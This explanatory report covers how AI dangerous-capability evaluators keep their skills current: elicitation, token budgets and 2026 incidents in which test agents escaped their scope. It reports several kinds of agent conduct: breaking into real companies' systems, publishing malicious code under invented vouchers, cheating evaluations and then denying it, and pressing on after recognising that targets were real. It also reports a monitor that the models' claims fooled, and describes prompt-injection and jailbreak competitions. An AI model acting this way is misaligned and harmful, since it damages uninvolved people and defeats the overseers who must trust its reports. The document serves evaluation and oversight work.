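# Keeping AI evaluators competent as AI models advance

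## What AI evaluators do and how their competence can fall behind

An AI evaluator is a person or team that tests an AI model to learn what it can do or tends to do. Much of the work concerns dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if misused or left unchecked, such as finding software flaws to attack or coaching a beginner through making a biological weapon. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments use them to anticipate what AI will be able to do. The occupation is only a few years old, and its subject matter changes several times a year as developers release new models. An evaluator who was good at the job eighteen months ago may not be good at it now and may be unable to tell.

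Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own testing teams, which see a model first and know most about how it was made. Governments run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which has studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable of their time, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outside firms and nonprofits also test models, and METR is the best known of these. Outsiders work on terms the developer sets. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the finished model and the model's unedited written reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted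 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### The work, from threat to verdict

Evaluators begin by choosing threats. With relevant specialists, they write down a path from something the model might do to a real harm, and look for the step that currently stops would-be attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this method in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If experts believe that hands-on laboratory work stops novices from making a pathogen, the evaluator tests whether the model can help novices complete that work. If the experts are wrong about which step stops attackers, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in a way that nobody examined.

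The evaluator then prepares the tasks. Question sets take the least effort, since a second model can mark the answers against a scheme written by experts. Agent tasks take more effort. The evaluator gives the model tools and a goal that requires many steps, such as finding a string of text hidden in a computer system. Studies that compare how well people do with and without the model take the most effort. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote before it changed its name, arranges these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days. A worrying or surprising result triggers one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in capability triggers several weeks of expert testing. Because developers often allow little time for testing before a release, AISI writes its tasks, its scoring rules and even a draft of its report before the model arrives.

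A model seldom shows its full ability at the first request. Elicitation means getting it to do so in a test, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A low score may only mean that the prompt was poor, that the model refused, or that it underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. AISI tunes prompts and settings, trains models further on the subject of the test, bypasses safeguards, and builds "scaffolding", software that lets a model use files or the internet and retry after errors. The institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker could. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks used to score it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual precaution. Staff tune on a small set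 of tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs on a separate, larger set.

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. (AISI uses the term more broadly, for any open-ended probing by domain experts.) A red-teamer may follow a script, asking for help with each known step of a crime, or may start with only a goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. The method is slow, and AISI usually tries each scenario only once, but it can reveal problems that no one anticipated. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the example of GPT-4o, whose speech mode sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering.

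Evaluators have to read the transcripts these tests produce, which are full records of what a model wrote and did. At METR, software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring instead of doing the task, and several people review the flagged runs before anyone computes a result. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it chose to detect cheating, so a different team with the same transcripts might have published a different number. Evaluators must also decide whether the measured level of performance makes a real attack easier, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the most challenging parts of the job.

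### The chance of finding a capability

Suppose a model does have some dangerous capability. For the evaluator to find it, the test has to cover it, the evaluator has to get the model to show it, and the evaluator then has to recognise what the transcript contains. As a formula:

P(find) = P(cover) × P(elicit) × P(recognise)

Here P(cover) is the probability that at least one task calls on the capability. P(elicit) is the probability that the model displays the capability, given such a task, and P(recognise) is the probability that the evaluator interprets the display correctly, given that it occurred. If any step fails, the evaluator misses a capability that the model has.

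As an illustration, not a measurement of any real team, if P(cover) is 0.8, P(elicit) is 0.7 and P(recognise) is 0.9, then P(find) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50. The evaluator misses the capability about half the time, even though each step usually succeeds. Perfecting recognition, the strongest step, would raise P(find) only to 0.56, while raising P(elicit) from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.65. Adding a second, equally good team would help more. If the two teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds the capability is about 0.75. If they share a task list, and so both miss whatever it omits, the chance is about 0.69.

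The values are hard to estimate in practice. Coverage is difficult to judge from the test alone, and AISI found that a model's performance varies so much between branches of hacking that a low score in one is little guide to its ability in the others. Evaluators sometimes discover a gap through an accident. OpenAI drew on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to build a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. On that test GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. This is a tendency rather than a capability, but the same three steps apply. On elicitation, AISI says that how much of a model's ability a test can draw out is an open scientific question. The answer also changes after the test, because a model that fails with today's tools may pass with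 next year's. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests treating results as valid for a limited time.

The three probabilities also tend to fall at the same time. An evaluator who has never heard of a technique will not write a task for it or prompt for it, and may well miss it in a transcript.

### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

When a release decision depends on an evaluation, a false alarm and a miss have very different consequences. A false alarm leads to more testing, which delays the release by some weeks but will probably expose the mistake. A miss ends the inquiry, and in a tiered scheme like AISI's, experts never examine a model that gets a clean result in the automated tier. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this asymmetry and notes that developers may therefore choose to test more models in depth than seems strictly necessary.

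How much more testing is worthwhile depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Let p be the probability that the capability is present, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. Further testing is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (M + F). If a miss is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm (again an illustrative figure), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Suppose the evaluator initially thought there was a 10% chance that the capability was present, and the test from the example above, which detects it half the time and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The probability drops only to about 5.3%, which is still above the threshold, so the evaluator should keep testing. If the test detected the capability nine times in ten, the same result would lower the probability to about 1%, and the evaluator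 could reasonably stop.

A developer can, at least in principle, withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If the current lag holds, a hacking ability that evaluators miss in a closed model will be available in a downloadable one within about half a year, and defenders will have lost the warning that evaluators could have given them.

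### How fast the models change

METR's standard measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a model released two and a half months after January's record-holder had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The uncertainty had also grown, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

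The most recent evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November assessment at Anthropic concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Two weeks later METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The overall trend looks solid enough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, though the horizons of individual models were much less certain.

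Evaluators can learn less from a model's transcripts when the model can work out more without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for the length of task that GPT-6 Astra can manage without writing out its reasoning. Based on data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

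Evaluators try to allow for the pace of AI progress. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach in the following six months, relying partly on the steadiness of the time-horizon trend. That safety margin depends on the trend holding, and a doubling of the rate reduces it. In October, AISI acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. AISI had just resumed most of its testing after a pause, which *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) traces to a cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people.

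### Skill decay, obsolescence and the capability gap

An evaluator's competence can fall behind in three ways, which people tend to treat as one. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Obsolescence is the loss of a skill's value because the thing it applied to has changed. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the evaluator and the model, and it can widen even if the evaluator's skills haven't declined. A rough way to distinguish them is to have the evaluator test an old model again. If she misses things she used to find in it, her skills have decayed. If she does as well as ever on the old model but badly on the new one, the cause is obsolescence or the capability gap, and up-to-date training should show which.

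An evaluator who used to write attack code by hand might spend a year supervising automated test runs. When she then opens a transcript in which the model assembles an attack, she can no longer tell at a glance that it would work. Her skill has faded even though such attacks haven't changed, so she needs to practice by writing attack code herself for some hours each month.

Red-teamers who rely on a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety rules, would gain little from practising them if developers have since fixed the weaknesses they exploit. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works generally, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Red-teamers whose prompts no longer work need training on the safeguards that models have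 now. Test materials also become outdated. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report, and they were too easy for the newer models however skilfully evaluators ran them.

A chemist can be in practice, have read the latest papers, and still be unable to judge a synthesis that a model has proposed. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), AISI has found that models far surpass PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. When the proposed route looks odd to her, she can't tell whether the model has made a mistake or the route relies on chemistry she doesn't know. She needs a laboratory test, a colleague with a narrower specialism, or a second model to check the first, because a refresher course won't settle the question.

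Such help has limits. Measured human completion times are scarce for tasks at the upper end of models' abilities. For its January 2026 suite, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. AI tools also cannot yet replace evaluators' judgement in designing tests. METR asked models to devise new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

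## Incidents in which evaluators worked from outdated assumptions

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI models being tested for hacking ability had acted against real people and companies outside the test. Their published accounts are the most direct evidence so far that evaluators relied on assumptions that newer models had made false.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

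AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one already in use. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for testing how well a model can carry out an attack. In 122 runs, agents built on seven models had to break into the networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, accounted for 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the 19 actions while trying to get malicious code into a public software project, inventing people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that several cases had come close to causing it.

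The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the team running the evaluation did not notice it. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. This fast response depended on the agent having used Tor, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

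AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. Real attackers download tools, and the institute wanted to know what a model could do under similar conditions. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, but admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The earlier judgement may well have been sound, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour can do little damage with an open connection. But the timeline of the worst case, which Willison (2026) reproduced from AISI's technical report, runs to 34.5 hours.

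AISI had also assumed that models with alignment training did not need an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not (OpenAI, 2026), but it did not tell them how they could use the open internet. AISI's staff knew how to restrict an agent's access, since they already applied fine-grained network controls in all their other evaluations. The problem was their outdated judgement about when to restrict access, rather than skill decay.

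In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go outside the permitted scope to solve the task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this can't be the full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

On 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which describes a similar incident in an earlier hacking test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI responded by further securing its own systems, which would not by itself have protected anyone else from an agent with an impossible task and internet access.

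AISI reported that by the time it resumed most of its testing in October, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reworked how it designs evaluations. In August it had said that internet access would need active justification instead of being the default, and that it would check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. It also planned an independent review by METR, though the two were still discussing the scope. METR does not appear to have published a review as of early December, so the public account of how AISI made its decisions comes from AISI itself.

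### A fictional company with a real domain

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that designs and runs hacking tests for AI developers. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the models did have access.

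In one scenario, the model's task was to attack a made-up company. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that this check missed a little-known domain with the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real site and broke into it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. OpenAI's models attacked a real website in the same way, after prompts that also ruled out internet access. In the other two incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and an unreleased research model broke into a company unconnected with the exercise.

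The mistake about internet access lasted for months. The first three incidents Anthropic found went back to April. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Irregular gives a plausible reason why nobody saw the problem. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and these incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. Ordinary security software is little help because it flags most of what a model does in a hacking test. A transcript of an attack on the real company looks much like one of an attack on the fictional company, so a reviewer has to notice who owns the target. A test environment can also go out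 of date even if the models stay the same, because someone may register a matching domain after the first check, so Irregular now wants to revalidate each scenario before every run.

Anthropic's interpretation of the transcripts also became outdated. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. In September it largely withdrew that interpretation, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added evidence that the internet was real. The model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should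 not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. In a test on the transcript, one of Anthropic's new automated monitors also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated and would have missed the attack.

AISI's researchers found the same pattern in simulated versions of their own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model calls the setting a simulation in its reasoning. That is a substantial change of practice for evaluators who learned to treat a model's written reasoning as a fair guide to what it believes.

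### Limits on computing time

Evaluators normally cap how much work a model may do on a task, often by limiting its tokens, the words and fragments of words that it reads and writes. A cap keeps tests affordable and makes models comparable, but it rests on the assumption that a larger budget would hardly change the result. That was roughly true of older models, which got stuck early and wasted the rest of their budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, reported that the assumption had been breaking down since November 2025. Recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

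AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If S(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, then over the range tested

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + d × log₂(B / B₀)

where B₀ is the smaller budget and d is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so d is about 5.4 percentage points. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would report a weak model. The money at stake in a single attempt was small. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeats.

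Later work measured the error. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the cap goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. (This horizon requires 80% success, where METR's standard measure requires 50%.) Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest ones first. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. The cap also made progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The effect varies by subject, and on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

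AISI knew about the problem but kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend. In May it explained that the cap "artificially lowers success rates", but that without one the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for comparing models, but reading the capped figure as the most a model can do would understate the horizon of the best models by a factor of about seven. In the formula for finding a capability, P(elicit) fell while the evaluators' procedure stayed the same.

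### Cheating that scores did not reveal

Cheating can make a model look stronger than it is, whereas a cap makes it look weaker. AISI counts a model as cheating if it breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the scoring software for the answer. The score doesn't show whether a model cheated, so AISI had a second model read the full transcripts of its hacking tests and look for attempts to cheat.

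Every model that AISI checked had tried to cheat, though no prompt encouraged it. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI regards these rates as lower bounds, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, so an evaluator can't predict the rate for a new model from its ability.

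When asked, the models did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published figures. That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise cheating, and AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

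### Engineering slips or failures of competence

A sceptic could blame much of this on ordinary engineering mistakes. Someone left a network connection open, someone else got a prompt wrong, and a name check was too shallow. Checklists catch mistakes like these, and following one takes no special understanding of the newest models. Irregular itself thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, considered the AISI incident "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters, but he wrote that two weeks after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

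The sceptic is mostly right about the Irregular incidents. Anthropic intended the environments to be sealed, and a proper test of the connection would have shown that they weren't. But there was also a failure of judgement behind the slip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In April Anthropic had begun to strengthen security across the company because its models had become so capable, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that a model can in principle solve each task. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

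The explanation does not fit AISI's decision on internet access well. Staff had configured the connection as they intended, and the practice was common in the field. The problem was the plan itself, so a checklist to confirm that internet access was on as planned would not have caught it.

How much damage a faulty set-up does also depends on the model. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that had no solution within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. By contrast, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of the kind seen in July more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Evaluators therefore have to check an old set-up again for each model, because a newer model can make it either safer or more dangerous.

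The models' own conduct also contributed, and better engineering would have contained that conduct but not eliminated it. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since assessed the AISI incident too and found severe overreach and dishonesty by the model. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

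It is less clear that more training for individual evaluators would have helped at AISI, whose technical team already had more than 30 researchers in 2024. In March 2026 the institute had released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their test environments, and in April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out which organisation was running it. People at AISI knew what agents had become capable of, but nobody used that knowledge to reopen the decision on internet access. A rule requiring a review whenever a much stronger model arrived might have led them to reopen it, much as a change to an aircraft can require its pilots to retrain. The token caps and the misread reasoning are closer to failures of competence in the usual sense, because evaluators in those cases had to learn something new about how models behave.

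### What the incidents say about frequency

Incident reports establish that lapses like these happen, even at well-resourced organisations, and let a reader trace how one led to the next. They are a poor guide to how often evaluators' assumptions are out of date. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. These rates differ mostly because the organisations counted different things. AISI had opened the internet to every agent in one difficult exercise, while Anthropic searched every cyber evaluation run in which it thought Claude could have got online. Neither figure is a rate of evaluator error. All ten of AISI's runs depended on the same decision about internet access, so they count as one evaluator lapse. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many comparable decisions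 evaluators had made and how many of those were also out of date, which none of the published accounts includes.

Chance also played a large part in which incidents became public. AISI's came to light through a Tor alert and Anthropic's through a competitor's disclosure. Anthropic later made a more systematic search, scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is reassuring, but only about one company and one kind of failure.

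The organisations also wrote these accounts themselves, and their first diagnoses may not hold up, as Anthropic's did not. Outsiders have had little evidence to check the accounts against. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models.

The larger gap in the record is in cases where evaluators missed a capability. An agent that attacks a stranger leaves network traffic, and sometimes the victim complains. But when a token cap stops a model just short of solving a dangerous task, nothing alerts the evaluators, because the transcript looks like any other failed attempt.

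## Comparisons of expert and novice testers

To count the misses that incident reports leave out, researchers can give many testers the same faulty system and compare what each finds. If the testers include both experts and novices, the comparison also indicates how much expertise helps.

Evaluators can be expert in different things. One may know a lot about the hazard, such as how someone would make a pathogen or break into a network. Another may know about models, such as how they respond to different prompts and where they tend to fail. A third may be good at testing itself, which means choosing what to try and noticing when something is wrong. Someone with one of these abilities may lack the others. A virologist, for example, may never have used a jailbreak. An institute that can't afford to hire and retrain everyone needs to know which ability adds most to the chance of finding a fault.

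### Three groups of usability testers

The most direct measurement comes from outside AI. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, asked 64 people to criticise a telephone banking system. They read the same printed record of a call, in which a customer entered every detail of a $1,000 transfer and only then learned that the system would not allow it. The record contained 16 known problems that could confuse callers or slow them down.

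The 31 novices were computer science students with no training in interface design. Another 19 were usability specialists, with graduate degrees, several years of work in the field, or both. The last 14 were "double specialists", who also had experience with telephone systems. On average, a novice found 22% of the problems, a usability specialist 41% and a double specialist 60%. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

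The two groups of specialists did about equally well on many of the problems. Much of the gap between them came from five problems related to using a telephone. For example, the menu gave the number to press before it described the option, so callers had to remember each number before they knew whether they wanted that option. Only 3% of novices and 11% of usability specialists noticed this, compared with 71% of double specialists. Nielsen concluded that the double specialists had met the problems of this kind of interface before, and were not necessarily better at usability in general.

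Novices did best on the most serious problems. More than half of them found each of the three that Nielsen ranked as worst. Dangerous capabilities in AI models are often harder to notice than a fault that ruins a phone call, so novices may be less likely to find them. For example, a model's ability to help with a pathogen may stay hidden until someone asks the right question.

Even the double specialists were bad at noticing what was missing. Only 21% of them pointed out that the system's error message didn't tell callers how to solve the problem. Across six interfaces, Nielsen found that evaluators often overlooked missing elements in printed designs but not in running systems. He suggests that people using a running system get stuck where the missing element should be, while people reading a printout turn the page. The printed and running systems were different products, so this explanation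 is tentative. If it is right, evaluators who only read transcripts may be slow to notice a check or a warning that a model left out.

These detection rates are probably too high. Nielsen compiled the list of problems partly from the evaluators' own reports, and had himself overlooked six of the 16. Any problem that all 64 people missed isn't on the list. The same difficulty arises in measuring the detection rates of AI evaluators, which is one reason to test them with planted flaws.

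### Years of experience

Nielsen grouped people by what they knew. Years on the job may predict performance much less well, at least when the task is to find security flaws in software. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective than the others.

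The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may be a readiness to report anything suspicious. That readiness can be useful when missing a vulnerability does much more harm than a false alarm, but comparing testers only by the real vulnerabilities they find will overrate those who flag everything.

A later online experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, suggests that reviewing code often and thinking about security while writing it matter more than years of experience. How well known the flaw is seems to matter even more. Participants were about seven times as likely to spot an opening for SQL injection, a textbook attack on databases, as to spot a related flaw not associated with a well-known attack. Many still missed the less familiar flaw after the researchers prompted them to look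 again.

Both this result and Nielsen's suggest that people mostly find the kinds of fault they already know. This is a problem for AI evaluators because a new model may do something that none of its predecessors could. An evaluator's good record with one system is therefore limited evidence of how well they will do with the next. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* likewise warns that a strong evaluator of usability won't consistently find many problems in every interface.

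### What a team can find

Individuals miss so much that the obvious remedy is to use several of them. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which individual evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the problems, but a group's combined list was much better because different people notice different things. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse recordings of the same four test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, 20% were on all four evaluators' lists and 46% were on only one.

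Hertzum and Jacobsen looked at this disagreement across several methods of usability testing, and according to MeasuringU they found agreement of between 5% and 65%. Experienced evaluators disagreed as well as novices. (Some of the disagreement depends on how researchers decide that two people have described the same problem.) It would be easy to conclude that the evaluators were careless, but competent people working independently will often disagree. Define agreement as the number of problems both people found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. If each person independently finds a share p of the problems, and all the problems are equally hard, then

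expected agreement = p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p)

For two usability specialists, with p = 0.41, this is only about 26%.

The same assumptions give a formula for the share of problems that a team will find. One tester misses a problem with probability 1 − p, so n independent testers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team therefore finds

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For novices, p is 0.22, so the formula predicts that five of them will find 1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71% of the problems. Nielsen also drew many random groups from his evaluators and combined their lists to estimate how real teams would have done. Groups of five novices found only 51% of the problems.

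| Testers | p | Team size | Formula | Found by random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.22 | 5 | 71% | 51% |
| Novices | 0.22 | 14 | 97% | just over 75% |
| Usability specialists | 0.41 | 3 | 79% | 74% |
| Usability specialists | 0.41 | 5 | 93% | 87% |
| Double specialists | 0.60 | 2 | 84% | 81% |
| Double specialists | 0.60 | 3 | 94% | 90% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, and by much more for novices. Their average of 22% combines a few problems that most of them saw with ten that at most a tenth of them saw, so each additional novice mostly finds the obvious problems again. If the formula is applied to each of the 16 problems separately, using the share of novices who found that problem, the results average 49% for a team of five. That is close to the 51% that the random groups found, so novices' tendency to miss the same problems explains nearly all of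 the shortfall.

Adding people with the same background does not help if none of them can notice the problem. None of the 31 novices noticed that the system used both "enter" and "press" for the same action. With p = 0, the formula gives a team of any size zero chance of noticing it. It would take about 40 novices to match one double specialist's chance of noticing that the menu gave numbers before descriptions.

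AI evaluators share blind spots if they learned the job from the same colleagues, start from the same collection of prompts, or use the same model to read transcripts. Mixing backgrounds doesn't always help. By the problem-by-problem calculation, one usability specialist and one double specialist would find about 74% of the bank's problems, while two double specialists would find about 80%, because double specialists already knew most of what usability specialists knew. A mixed team is better when each member can see something the others can't, as probably happens when a virologist works with someone who knows models well.

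### Red-teaming competitions

Public competitions in which hundreds of people attack the same AI models could help measure the effect of expertise, provided there are results for each person. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of the largest, which Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with support from AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. These combined totals don't show whether experts did better than novices.

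*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition in more detail. Participants hid instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as an email, and tried to make the agent do something harmful without telling its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

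The 50 participants with the most successful attacks, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this pattern to a small number of skilled people. But the 50 participants with the most attempts also accounted for roughly 88% of all attempts. If these were mostly the same people, they made about 4,800 attempts each, everyone else made about 79, and both groups succeeded about 3.2% of the time. The leaders would then have been more persistent than the others but no more likely to succeed on a given attempt. They could still have been more skilled if they spent more of their time on the harder models.

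The team formula also gives one person's chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts, if n stands for attempts instead of testers. Attacks on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, someone who made 79 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of at least one success, while someone who made 4,800 would be almost certain to succeed. An organiser who recorded only whether each person had broken the model would therefore credit some people with skill when they had only spent more time trying.

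There is some evidence that a few people had unusually good ideas. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in a family that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. However, the researchers grouped attacks into families by similar wording, so each family was likely to come from one person. Others may have had the same idea and worded it differently.

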